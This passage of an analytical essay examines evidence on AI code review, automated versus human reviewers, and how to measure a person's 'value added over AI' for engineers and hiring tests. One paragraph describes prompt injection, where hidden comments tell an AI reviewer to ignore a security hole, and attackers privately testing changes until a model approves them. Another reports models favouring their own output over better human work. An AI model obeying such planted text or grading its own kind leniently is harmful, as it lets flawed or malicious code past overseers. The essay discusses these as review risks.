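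To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, relative to coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same month. They found about a 1.5-fold increase at the level of use reached in April 2026. The rest of the rise occurred across all developers at once, so it could reflect better AI reviewers and models or something unrelated, and the true effect of AI could be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 2.09-fold. Even the 1.5-fold estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them. Two methods with stricter comparison groups gave increases at adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero.

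The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were writing code, while the number of people reviewing grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a substantive human review, meaning at least one written comment, fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around half.

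Applying those shares to the growth in volume shows what happened to the number of reviews.

| For every 100 pull requests before | Before | April 2026 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person, with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person, without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by AI or another automatic tool | 19 | 260 |

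People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, roughly in line with there being 1.5 times as many reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. Nearly all the additional work went to approvals without comment and to automated review, and about nine times as many changes merged or closed without human review. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so each reviewer would have had perhaps three and a half times as many lines to read.

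Yet the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next one or two weeks. If the lost human reviews had been stopping many obviously broken changes, both numbers should have got worse. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and that seems right. It also gives Monperrus some support, because the company removed a lot of human attention and neither measure got worse.

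Defects can do more damage even when the share of changes that are reverted stays flat. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold while pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so customers may have met more broken changes even though a smaller fraction of changes were broken. A team can also fix a fault without reverting anything. Suppose 2 in 100 merged changes used to contain a serious defect and the team reverted half of them. Weaker review now lets through 3 in 100, but agents make it quick to write a correction, so the team reverts only a third. The revert rate is 1% both times, although defects have risen by half. Bug fixes per developer did grow faster than pull requests, 2.6-fold against 1.8-fold, but He et al. had no issue-tracker data, so they couldn't tell whether those fixes repaired old bugs or new ones.

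The revert rate is least useful for detecting the failures that matter most. One additional disaster in 5,000 changes would raise it by 0.02 percentage points, too little to notice in a chart. An undiscovered security hole causes no revert, and neither does code that becomes harder to change each month. This case also cannot show how good the automated reviewers were, because nearly everyone got them at about the same time and the company had no comparable group of changes without them.

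### How AI reviewers perform

Studies of public code find that developers act on AI reviews less often than on human ones. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests by coding agents on GitHub that had received comments but no formal verdict. Of the 1,176 with comments only from people, 68.4% were merged, compared with 45.2% of the 281 with comments only from review bots. Authors or maintainers closed 34.9% of the bot-only group without merging, compared with 21.6% of the human-only group.

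Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should not replace people, and blame noisy comments for the difference. Using a keyword search, they found that in 60% of the 98 abandoned, bot-reviewed pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments mentioned crashes, security, design or similar problems. But they did not run the same search on merged pull requests or on human comments, so noise may be just as common there. Also, the most common bot among the 98 was a security scanner, a narrower tool than a general AI reviewer.

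The merge rates also have a simpler explanation. People comment on changes they care about, and a maintainer who doesn't want a feature may leave the review to the bot and close the pull request later. Merge rates are a poor measure of reviewers anyway, because part of a reviewer's job is to stop bad changes.

Zhong and colleagues came closer to measuring usefulness by tracking how often developers in 300 open-source projects adopted reviewers' code suggestions. Developers adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. The adopted AI suggestions were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity. The gap shows that a typical AI suggestion is less convincing, but it doesn't show which reviewer helped more. If an AI makes ten suggestions and a person makes three, those rates give about 1.7 adopted suggestions each, but the code's author has to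 read seven more comments from the AI. Whether the extra comments are worth reading depends on what the suggestions were.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) comes closer to a proper test, because its researchers knew where the defects were. They had two of Anthropic's cheaper models, Haiku and Sonnet, try to repair 25 pull requests that broke a rule and 5 clean ones. The models did not repair detectably more defects with a review from GitHub Copilot at its default settings than they did alone. On the clean pull requests, each model changed code unnecessarily in 12 of 15 runs after reading Copilot's comments. Copilot also repeatedly failed to review one pull request.

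These results are evidence against the common practice of running one AI review with default settings and letting an agent act on it. They are weaker evidence against AI review in general, because the models did better with the external feedback the researchers were testing, which was also automatic, and because a cheap model can fail to fix a defect that the reviewer described correctly. The experiment also included no human reviewers, who might have missed the same rule violations.

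### The missing experiment

Researchers would need to give human and AI reviewers the same changes, with known defects, to settle whether people find problems that AI reviewers miss. Monperrus asks for such a benchmark, and *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes one that would insert bugs and security holes into realistic pull requests and compare reviewers on what they find, what they wrongly flag and whether their repairs work.

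Average scores for AI and human reviewers would not be enough to decide whether one can replace the other. Suppose an AI reviewer finds 70 of 100 serious defects and a person working alone finds 40. The AI is the better reviewer, but a team deciding whether to add the person needs to know how many of the AI's 30 missed defects the person would find.

| Which defects the person finds | Found by the AI | Added by the person | Found by both together |
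|---|---|---|---|
| Only easy ones, which the AI also finds | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 40% of any group, whatever the AI finds | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| All the ones the AI misses, and 10 others | 70 | 30 | 100 |

By the formula for the value of a single review, a half-hour human review of a payment change after this AI review would lose $60 in the first row, and gain $1,140 in the second and $2,940 in the third. So human review of risky changes could still be well worth paying for even if AI reviewers scored far above people on a benchmark.

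A company can run a small version of this experiment on itself by planting 40 known defects in copies of real changes. It would learn more this way than by having people reread a random sample of the changes that AI approved, because defects are rare. If 2% of changes contain one, rereading 50 changes takes 25 hours and turns up one defect on average, even if the readers miss nothing. If the AI finds 28 of the 40 planted defects, its true catch rate for such defects is probably between about 55% and 85%. Giving the other 12 to people would show what they add. The planted defects have to resemble real ones, however, and engineers may find it hard to invent mistakes that neither they nor the AI would think of.

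### Shared blind spots

An AI reviewer may miss the same things as an AI author, especially if both run on the same model, just as the engineer's test for discount codes repeated her mistake about capital letters. Catalini and colleagues' objection to having AI check AI matters a great deal for Monperrus's proposal, which depends on a second agent catching the first one's mistakes.

If two AI reviewers each miss 30% of serious defects and their misses are unrelated, only 9% get past both. If the second misses everything the first missed, 30% get through and the second review catches nothing new. Monperrus acknowledges the problem and recommends combining several models from different families, with specialized ones for security. This should help, but models from different companies may have learned from much of the same public code, and nobody has measured how far their misses overlap in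 code review. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* could not measure this overlap from GitHub records, because the records don't identify the models involved or the real defects. GitHub, by contrast, says that AI is particularly good at catching the mistakes AI makes, and offers no data.

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of leading models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models scored 65% on average against the standard Epoch expects of human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

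If the same bias affects code review, an AI reviewer will be too generous to AI-written code, and a second agent's approval will be weaker evidence that the code is good. It is uncertain how far the finding carries over, because Epoch's tasks are mostly research and writing, where quality is a matter of judgment. Running a program can show whether it charges the wrong price, regardless of the reviewer's taste. The bias would do more harm when a reviewer has to decide whether a design is good or a change is worth having. Hiding who wrote the code is the obvious precaution, which *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* also suggests for experiments.

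People share blind spots too. Two engineers on the same team may both assume that customers type discount codes in capitals. A reviewer who starts with an agent's confident description may check only the changes it mentions. OWASP calls anchoring on the description the most common failure in reviewing agents' work, because agents often change files that the description leaves out.

A second reviewer is useful because they know something the author did not or look at the change in a different way. Someone from the team that owns the reading pane brings that knowledge. An AI reviewer with access to the reading pane's code and records of how slowly images load for real customers might too, even if it runs on the same model as the author. Giving the reviewer different information, or having it run the program where the author only read the code, may matter as much as choosing a different model.

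Attackers are harder to deal with. Monperrus and OWASP warn about prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the AI reviewer in a comment or other text in the code, for example telling it to ignore a security hole. Monperrus says there is no complete defence. An attacker who knows which model a project uses could also privately test versions of a malicious change until the model approves one. He can't do that with a human maintainer, although he can still fool one.

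### The PHP flaws

The strongest recent evidence for AI checking comes from security. PHP is an open-source programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026, its maintainers issued emergency patches for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that researchers had found in audits using AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI called it one of the most serious security issues in recent memory and said that advanced AI had found it before attackers did. The flaws were in released versions of PHP, so every human reviewer who had looked at that code had missed them.

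The vulnerabilities were also urgent to fix. Arghire (2026) reported on 21 October, in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, that several security companies had seen attempts to exploit them before the patches came out.

This shows that AI can find important defects that people have missed, so it's wrong to claim that only people can do the checking. It doesn't show how often AI does so, because only the successes make the news. Auditing is also a different job from reviewing a pull request. An auditor can search a whole codebase for weeks to answer one question, such as whether an outsider can run commands on the server, and can prove that a flaw is real by building a working attack. A reviewer gets one change and has to look for anything wrong with it.

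A month later, PHP patched seven more critical flaws that could let attackers run their own code on a server. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, notes that one of them was an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, one of the most closely watched bugs of the year. Whether people, AI or both had checked that fix, finding a flaw is a separate task from confirming that a fix is complete, and success at the first is little evidence of success at the second.

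The flaws also make AI review more necessary, whatever one thinks of human review, because attackers can use the same models to search a project's published code. If a model can find a hole for a few dollars and the project doesn't run it, an attacker may find the hole first.

### What automation does for each purpose

AI review is most useful for finding defects. More than 95% of the AI comments that Zhong and colleagues classified were about defects or code improvement. For routine changes with good tests, the evidence from He and colleagues gives a team little reason to require a human reviewer, and the third premise is probably already false there. For payments, logins and similar code, the same evidence is too weak to justify removing the human reviewer, because the most worrying failures are rare and don't show up in revert rates. AI review should supplement human review of that code.

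Checking whether a change solves the right problem is harder to automate, because the answer often isn't written down. An AI reviewer can compare the discount fix with the issue, which says that customers can use the same code twice. It can't tell from the issue whether the shop's owner also objects to customers combining two different codes. An agent could ask, but someone who knows the business has to answer.

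Agents are good at part of the work of keeping a design coherent. An agent can search a million lines for an existing function that tidies up discount codes, often more thoroughly than a tired colleague would. But deciding whether the shop should handle discounts in one place or three requires a view of where the product is going. Monperrus says that this decision belongs in design documents and meetings, and that reviews of single changes never handled it well. The Microsoft findings on comments support his second point. However, Newman and colleagues found that authors now discuss designs less in advance, and one of their interviewees wanted design and code in a single pull request. If a team that works like that removes human review, nobody but the author considers the design.

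An AI can explain any piece of code on request, and Monperrus thinks this spreads knowledge better than a busy colleague's occasional remarks. It does reduce the harm when the only person who understands the payment system leaves. But people have to know that there is something to ask about. An engineer who never read last month's change won't know that the discount rules are odd, and so won't think to ask before building on them. Reviewers also seem to be learning less. Of those whom Newman and colleagues surveyed, 50% said review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, and 28% disagreed. Monperrus expects informal conversation to suffer, and recommends pair programming, design discussions and mentoring to make up for it. These also take engineers' time, so a company that stops reviewing saves fewer hours than it spent on review.

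A person must be accountable for code even when an AI reviews it, but that person doesn't always have to read the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved around half of all changes without commenting. Some of them had surely read the code carefully and found nothing to say. Where they hadn't read it carefully, their approval wasn't a real check. It would have been safer to let the AI approve those changes openly and to name the manager who made that rule as accountable for the results.

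## What "value added over AI" means

A human reviewer's "value added over AI" can be defined as whatever she finds that the team's AI reviewer misses, and the same definition can be extended to an engineer's whole job. The phrase has no settled definition, and the people who came closest to one were working on different problems. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, asked whether doctors know anything useful that no algorithm could get from a patient's records. The programmer Sean Goedecke asks engineers what they do that a model wouldn't do in their place. Since 2025, researchers have also published formulas for what a person adds to an AI's predictions, and a coding test meant to measure that contribution.

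The definition that best fits all of these is the result a person reaches with AI minus the AI baseline on the same work. The AI baseline is the result the AI reaches when nobody with the relevant skill contributes. Suppose an agent, given only a customer's complaint, stops people from using a discount code twice but still treats uppercase and lowercase versions as different codes. An engineer notices and has the agent fix that too. Her value added is only the handling of capitals, because the agent would have produced the rest of the fix without her, even if her name is on all of it.

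### Value over replacement

Baseball statisticians rate a player by how much more he contributes than a replacement-level player, someone the team could sign quickly and cheaply. Goedecke's *Value over replacement in software engineering* (2025) applies the idea to programmers. Goedecke is a staff engineer on GitHub Copilot, according to Smashing Magazine's *Person Of The Week* (2025). If an engineer writes the signup page for a new group of customers who bring in $5 million a year, the literal value of her work is some reasonable share of that money. Her value over replacement is only what another engineer in her job would not have done, or would have done more slowly. Goedecke uses literal value to judge whether an engineer earns her salary, and value over replacement to judge whether she deserves a promotion. He warns that it is easy to imagine the replacement as much worse or much better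 than a typical engineer.

Goedecke defines the replacement as the median engineer the company could hire at that level, which is a higher bar than baseball's. An AI is closer to the baseball meaning, because anyone can get one today for very little. His *You have to beat the models at something* (2026) makes AI the replacement instead. He says a median engineer was still worth paying in the 2010s because there was no cheaper way to get code written. Now that writing code costs about a hundred dollars a month, he says, an engineer has to explain why she is worth a hundred or a thousand times more.

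Goedecke calls someone who copies requests into an agent and submits the output as her own work a "meat proxy". By definition she adds no value, and the company pays her salary on top of the cost of the agent. He says that not using AI at all would be better, since she would probably do at least some things better than the model. That is only true if she can tell which things those are. An engineer who would succeed at 30% of her tasks by hand, when an agent would succeed at 70%, does her employer far more harm by refusing to use it than by copying and pasting.

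Goedecke looks at the mistakes that models still make to find what is left for people. He rarely sees invented functions or simple logic errors any more. He does see errors of ignorance, such as rewriting something the codebase already has or making the change in the wrong system, and errors of paranoia, such as checking three times for a value that nobody changes or building a complicated system to avoid data that is ten milliseconds old. A bright engineer might make the same mistakes in her first week. Catching them takes familiarity with the codebase and the confidence to tell a persuasive agent that half its code is unnecessary.

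He also thinks clear technical writing will last. AI companies can automatically grade a program or a piece of mathematics, so they can train models on millions of examples, but they have no such test for good prose. Many readers have learned to skip text that looks AI-written, so colleagues are more likely to read a strategy document written by a person.

Goedecke offers no counts for any of this. The survey by Newman and colleagues gives his point about ignorance some support, since more reviewers said they see duplicated functions more often than said less often. But familiarity depends partly on what a team has written down. If an engineer documents which system handles discounts, the agent can use that knowledge too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, also advertises work on loosely defined problems across several codebases. Goedecke admits that what engineers do better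 than models changes over time. He says engineers were still better at making working changes to large codebases at the start of 2026, but not later that year.

### Three engineers

In a hypothetical example, a team's agent passes 70 of 100 tasks when someone who can't program gives it the task descriptions. Three engineers do comparable tasks, first alone and then with the agent.

| Engineer | Alone | With AI | Uplift | Compared with the median engineer using AI | Value added over AI |
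|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 75% | +15 | 0 | +5 |
| B | 30% | 82% | +52 | +7 | +12 |
| C | 65% | 66% | +1 | −9 | −4 |

The ranking by solo skill is C, A, B, and the ranking by value added is B, A, C. An employer who hired on an unaided coding test would choose C, who makes the agent's results worse.

An engineer can decide whether to use AI by looking at uplift, the gain over working alone, but this measure makes weak programmers look better than they are. B's uplift is 52 points, but she would have gained 40 of those by handing everything to the agent, so only 12 depend on her.

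Synergy usually means that the pair does better than either member alone. For these three engineers it equals value added, because the agent alone scores higher than any of them alone. A fourth engineer who scored 80% alone and 83% with AI would have a value added of 13 points but a synergy of only 3, because she scores higher alone than the agent does. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that human–AI teams on average did worse than the better of the two alone.

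C could fall below the agent by changing work that was already right. An engineer's value added is the number of tasks she gets right that the agent would have failed, minus the number she gets wrong that it would have passed.

| Engineer | Rescued, of the 30 the agent fails | Spoiled, of the 70 the agent passes | Passed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 75 |
| B | 14 | 2 | 82 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 66 |

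B might be a former shop manager who programs poorly but knows how discounts should work, so she spots wrong results and leaves good code alone. C is a capable programmer who rewrites code to her own taste.

When everybody does the same work, the baseline doesn't affect their ranking, because subtracting it lowers every score by 70 points. An employer choosing between A and B only needs their scores with AI. The baseline matters when deciding whether to employ anyone for this work, or when comparing people who do different work. For example, an engineer who passes 80% of payment tasks, when the agent alone passes 50%, adds much more than one who passes 90% of web-page tasks, when the agent alone passes 88%.

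### Whether working with AI is a separate ability

The example assumes that someone can be poor at a task alone and good at it with AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tested this with data from 667 people and 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and nine more with a chatbot, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of each question together. Estimating two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI, predicted held-out answers clearly better than estimating a single ability.

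The correlation between solo ability and ability with AI was 0.34, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The best solo performers were likely, but not certain, to do well with AI. Three solo questions measure a person's ability poorly, so Riedl and Weidmann repeated the analysis with people who had answered six. The correlation rose to 0.64, and the upper end of its interval was 0.79. Even at 0.79, solo ability would leave 38% of the variation in ability with AI unexplained. This is good evidence that rankings change when people work with AI, but a complete reversal like the one among the three engineers would be unusual.

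People who were good with AI also tended to write prompts that took account of what information the AI had and what it still needed. Riedl and Weidmann call this theory of mind, which in psychology means working out what someone else knows and intends. Theory of mind predicted how well people did with AI, but did not clearly predict how well they did alone. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that a well-specified prompt might get a better answer even if its writer did not reason this way.

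Their measure of synergy differs from value added. They take people's gain over working alone, which was 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama, and then estimate how much of it came from more than copying the AI's answers. People improved on questions that the AI could not answer alone, so they were not only copying.

Their averages also allow a rough estimate of value added. People scored 55.5% alone, so with these gains they would score about 80% with GPT-4o and 72% with Llama. Alone, GPT-4o scored 71% and Llama 39%, so people added about 9 points to GPT-4o and 33 to Llama, more than three times as much. Riedl and Weidmann assigned the models at random, so the two groups of people should have been similar.

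They also analysed an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice and explanations but could not reply. Almost all the benefit came from accepting correct advice. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people working alone. A reviewer who reads an agent's finished change and its confident description, without questioning either, may be in a similar position. That is a guess, since neither experiment involved programming and the chatbots are now old.

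The closest study of programming is *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), in which 45 students and recent graduates each did two tasks alone and two with Copilot, with an hour for each. Pass rates were 18.9% for people alone, 0.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 alone and 31.1% for people using Copilot. That is a value added of 30 points over the AI alone and an uplift of 12 points over people alone. The 30 points are mostly a result of the design, because the researchers kept a type of task only if leading models almost always failed it. They made the tasks hard for models by using unclear requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code. The study shows that people can add a great deal where the AI is weak, but not how common such tasks are in ordinary programming.

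### The value of the person, given the AI

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, provide the mathematics for a person who makes a decision with an AI's advice. They define the value of a piece of information as the most it could reduce the expected loss from a decision if someone used it perfectly. Write v(H) for the value of what the human knows, v(A) for the value of what the AI supplies, and v(A, H) for the value of both together. The value of the AI, given the human, is then

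v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H).

Amin and colleagues want to know whether to give a person an AI assistant, so they subtract what the person could do alone. An employer with an AI who is wondering whether to add a person should subtract what the AI could do alone:

v(H | A) = v(A, H) − v(A).

Guo and colleagues published a formula in 2025 that works in both directions, and they point out that it can measure what people contribute beyond an AI's predictions. Subtracting one of the equations above from the other gives

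v(A | H) − v(H | A) = v(A) − v(H).

The better of the two alone is therefore always the one that adds more to the other.

Suppose a team loses $100,000 a year if it merges changes with no checking. With perfect use of an AI reviewer's findings it would lose $40,000, with an engineer's knowledge alone $70,000, and with both $30,000. The AI alone saves $60,000 and the engineer alone saves $30,000, but together they save only $70,000 because they would catch many of the same defects. Adding the engineer to the AI therefore saves another $10,000, while adding the AI to the engineer saves another $40,000.

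Neither figure can be negative, because a perfect decision-maker could always ignore useless information. But people don't use information perfectly. If the engineer sometimes overrules the AI when it is right, and the team's actual loss with both is $45,000, her mistakes have cancelled out her $10,000 and cost the team another $5,000. Her actual value added is v(H | A) minus the cost of her mistakes in combining the two sources. So C, whose result was −4 points, could still know things the agent doesn't.

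Alur and colleagues found such hidden knowledge in a hospital emergency department. They studied patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut, whom doctors had to admit or send home. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. But among patients with nearly identical scores and records, the doctors' decisions still predicted who needed a hospital bed, so they were using something that the score left out. Replacing the doctors with the score would have lost that information. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) extends the method to college advisers, who learn about students' interests and struggles in meetings. It cautions that when people act on cases as well as predict them, passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient to prove expertise.

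Two sources that are nearly useless alone can also be valuable together. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one has assessed a patient and flags them, the chance of disease is 6.5%, perhaps too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient for independent reasons, it is 83%.

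How v(H | A) changes as AI improves depends on where the person's knowledge comes from. Amin and colleagues model a better AI as one that has absorbed more of the information available to it. Suppose an engineer knows 100 things that matter to her team's changes. Sixty of them are written down in the code, the documents or the issue list, and she learned the other 40 from customers and colleagues. An AI that has absorbed a random quarter of the written material knows about 15 of the 100. One that has absorbed all of it knows 60, so she adds only the other 40. This supports Goedecke's advice about familiarity only for knowledge that nobody has written down. The AI could learn some of that too if the company starts recording its meetings and lets the agent read the transcripts.

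Amin and colleagues also show how a knowledgeable person using AI can do worse than the AI alone. In their model, she treats the AI's advice as independent of what she already knows, when both rest partly on the same evidence. For example, a reviewer might read in the pull request that a function is used in only one place, get the same claim from an AI reviewer that read the same description, and feel twice as sure. If the AI keeps improving and the person never learns to correct for this, the AI alone eventually does better than she does with its help. Someone who combined her own knowledge with the AI's advice perfectly would always add something, however good the AI became. The result therefore depends on people not learning, and on this one mistake fairly representing how they misuse AI advice.

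### A rising baseline

Headroom is the gap between the AI baseline and the best possible result, so it is the most anyone can add. The three engineers had 30 points of headroom. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly headroom can shrink. It covers 240 freelance projects, including product design, architecture, video and data analysis, that professionals had already completed in a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good.

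In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The next best model in the same table, Claude Opus 5.5, had 21.3%, so the baseline also depends heavily on which model a company buys.

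A freelancer who always delivers work as good as the professionals' did would have seen her value added over the best agent on these projects fall from 97.5 points in October 2025 to 58.7 points in November 2026, even though the quality of her work did not change.

The index doesn't measure software engineering. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development, the programming of servers and databases, because their judges couldn't easily evaluate it in a web browser. Each project is also scored only as a success or a failure, so the 58.7 points leave out anything the freelancer does better than the original professional. Part of the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months came from better tools around the models, but the rise is too large to dismiss.

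The three engineers show what a rising baseline does to particular people. Let r be the share of the agent's failures that an engineer rescues, s the share of its successes that she spoils, and b the baseline. Then

value added = r(1 − b) − s·b,

which is zero when b = r/(r + s). As b rises, there is less to rescue and more to spoil.

| Engineer | Value added at a 40% baseline | At 70% | At 85% | Baseline at which it reaches zero |
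|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +14 | +5 | +0.4 | 86% |
| B | +27 | +12 | +5 | 94% |
| C | +5 | −4 | −8 | 56% |

C was useful with an agent that passed 40% of tasks but became a liability when the agent improved, even though her programming got no worse. The calculation assumes that r and s stay the same. In practice, the remaining failures are probably harder to rescue, so r would fall. But an engineer can lower s by learning to leave good work alone, which seems worth doing. Riedl and Weidmann estimated that with the more accurate of their two models, most of the remaining cases where AI made people's answers worse occurred even though the AI's advice was correct.

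An engineer who adds less per task can still add more in total. Engineer B added 12 tasks in every 100 at the 70% baseline and adds only 4.6 at the 85% baseline. But if better agents let the team attempt 300 tasks in the same period, 4.6 in every 100 comes to about 14 tasks. This requires the team to have 300 tasks worth doing and B to review three times as many without becoming careless. Either condition may fail, but a falling percentage alone does not show that an engineer is worth less money.

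### Cases that strain the definition

Suppose an engineer reads an agent's change, alters nothing and signs her name to it. If "the result" means whether the code works, her value added is zero. If the law or a customer's contract requires a named person's approval, the AI baseline is software that the company can't use, so her signature adds the whole value of the change. But any other qualified engineer could add the same value by signing, so it comes from the role and doesn't measure her skill. If fear of blame makes her read more carefully, the benefit of that extra care is her own contribution, and it will appear in the defects she catches.

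The engineer who built the agents' tools has the opposite problem, because her work is inside the baseline. Suppose the agent passes 55% of tasks as the vendor sells it, and 70% with the test environment and instructions that she wrote. If the company measures her against 70%, she seems to have added nothing. Measured against 55%, she has raised the pass rate by 15 points for the whole team, or 150 more tasks in every 1,000. She should be measured against the AI without her tools, and her colleagues against the AI with them. Goedecke doubts that such value lasts, because he expects commercial products to adopt the features of a home-made "software factory", a system of several agents working together. If the vendor's next version passes 68% of tasks without her tools and only 70% with them, her contribution falls to 2 points.

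Any comparison "on the same work" leaves out the value of choosing the right problem. Suppose an engineer notices that customers abandon their orders because the discount box hides the payment button. She tells an agent, which moves the box in ten minutes. The agent would always pass the task "move the discount box", so her value added on that task is zero, but without her nobody would have set it. Goedecke's 2025 essay treats this as the clearest case of value over replacement, because a replacement would have done the assigned work but not had the same idea. The Remote Labor Index excludes such ideas, since every project comes with a written brief that contains everything needed to complete it. To count them, an employer has to compare a month of the team's work with a month in which the AI chose what to do. The baseline in that comparison is not zero, because an agent with access to the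 shop's sales records could also suggest improvements.

Most of a reviewer's value can come from preventing one rare disaster, and she may never get the chance. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that her team will merge a $5 million defect that the AI reviewers miss, and she would catch half of those. She is worth $250,000 a year on average, but in 95 years out of 100 she catches no such defect, and there is about a 60% chance that she will have caught none after ten years. Pass rates and revert rates both hide such a defect. Because her record can't reveal her expected value, the company has to estimate it another way, for example by comparing how she and an AI reviewer do on the planted defects. A colleague who did catch a disaster may just have been assigned the right change to review.

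Finally, no AI works entirely alone, because somebody has to start it. Luo and colleagues tested Copilot both with no human help and with a researcher who dealt only with procedural failures and gave no hints about the solution. The share of each task's tests that Claude Sonnet 4 passed was 19% with no help and 30% with the researcher's help. People working with Copilot passed 50%, so they added 31 points over the first baseline and 20 over the second. The 20-point figure is the better measure of what people add, because getting a stuck program going again requires no engineering skill.

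The baseline also depends on how much money and equipment the AI gets. For its mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and usually $50 to spend, or $150 for Fable 5. A separate critic agent reviewed the work and sent it back for improvement. Engineers designed this setup, but nobody with a designer's or an architect's skill helped with the individual projects. A company should likewise use as its baseline the best arrangement it could run without the person whose contribution it is measuring. If it compared her with a bare chatbot, it would credit her with work that its ordinary tools already do, and if it compared her with an agent that follows her own carefully written instructions, it would hide her contribution.

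### A skill, a job or a moment

Value added over AI is specific to a person, a model, a set of tools and a list of tasks, and it can change when any of them does. The two groups in Riedl and Weidmann's data had similar abilities but very different value added, only because one had a better chatbot. Luo and colleagues say that whether one of their tasks needs a person also depends on the current models, so some that needed one in 2025 will stop needing one.

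The rates at which an engineer rescues and spoils an agent's work are closer to a skill. Riedl and Weidmann found some evidence that such rates reflect a stable ability. They estimated each person's ability with AI twice, once from questions the AI could answer alone and once from questions it could not, and the two estimates had a correlation of 0.80. But each person used only one model, for nine questions, so it is unknown whether someone who works well with this year's model will work equally well with the next.

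A company deciding whether it needs a reviewer for its payment code can use value added to judge the job. It should estimate what any competent person in that job would add to the AI it has now, and repeat the estimate when it changes models. The job may no longer be worth its cost, even if the reviewer has improved. Using the same figure to rate her performance would penalize her for improvements in the AI. It would be fairer to compare her with colleagues who use the same AI on similar work, which is close to what Goedecke proposed in 2025. Luo and colleagues urge extreme caution about using their own test for hiring or performance reviews, because it may be biased and cannot measure everything that makes an engineer good.

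## Testing engineers when AI is allowed

Employers can judge current engineers on a year of work but have only an hour or two with a job applicant. Until recently, they spent most of that time watching the applicant write code. An applicant with an AI assistant can now paste in the question and submit the reply, in which case a passing score measures the AI's ability rather than the applicant's.

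Examiners faced a milder form of this problem when they first allowed calculators. They had to check which mathematics questions a calculator could answer by itself and write others that still needed a student. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that a calculator doesn't decide what to compute, while an AI can often do the whole task. They work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing a commercial test of how well people in many professions work with AI. This gives them an interest in showing that such a test is possible, but anyone can check their mathematics.

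### The AI floor

Peh and colleagues define the AI floor, written c, as the highest chance of passing a question with a strategy that takes little effort and none of the skill the question should measure. For example, a candidate might paste the whole task into the AI and send back the reply, paste it in pieces, or pass each new message along.

They then assume that a candidate who can do the human part of a question passes it, and one who can't falls back on the cheap strategy. If F is the chance that she can do the human part, her chance of passing is

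P = c + (1 − c)F.

Suppose one candidate can do the human part of 70% of questions like this and another only 30%. A floor of 0.5 raises their pass rates to 85% and 65%, which narrows the gap between them from 40 points to 20.

Testing researchers have long used the same equation for multiple-choice questions, which people can pass by guessing. Anyone who guesses among four options is right about a quarter of the time. An AI floor can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and every candidate passes a question that the AI always solves.

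Halving the gap costs more than half of what the employer learns. The information in a question is the square of how steeply the pass rate rises with ability, divided by P(1 − P), the amount of chance variation in the result. Take a candidate whose ability matches the question's difficulty, so that F is 0.5. The floor multiplies the steepness by (1 − c), and so its square by (1 − c)². It also reduces the chance variation, from 1/4 to (1 − c²)/4. The share of the information that survives is therefore

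(1 − c)² / (1 − c²) = (1 − c) / (1 + c).

| AI floor | Information kept | Questions needed, for each one without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 82% | 1.2 |
| 0.20 | 67% | 1.5 |
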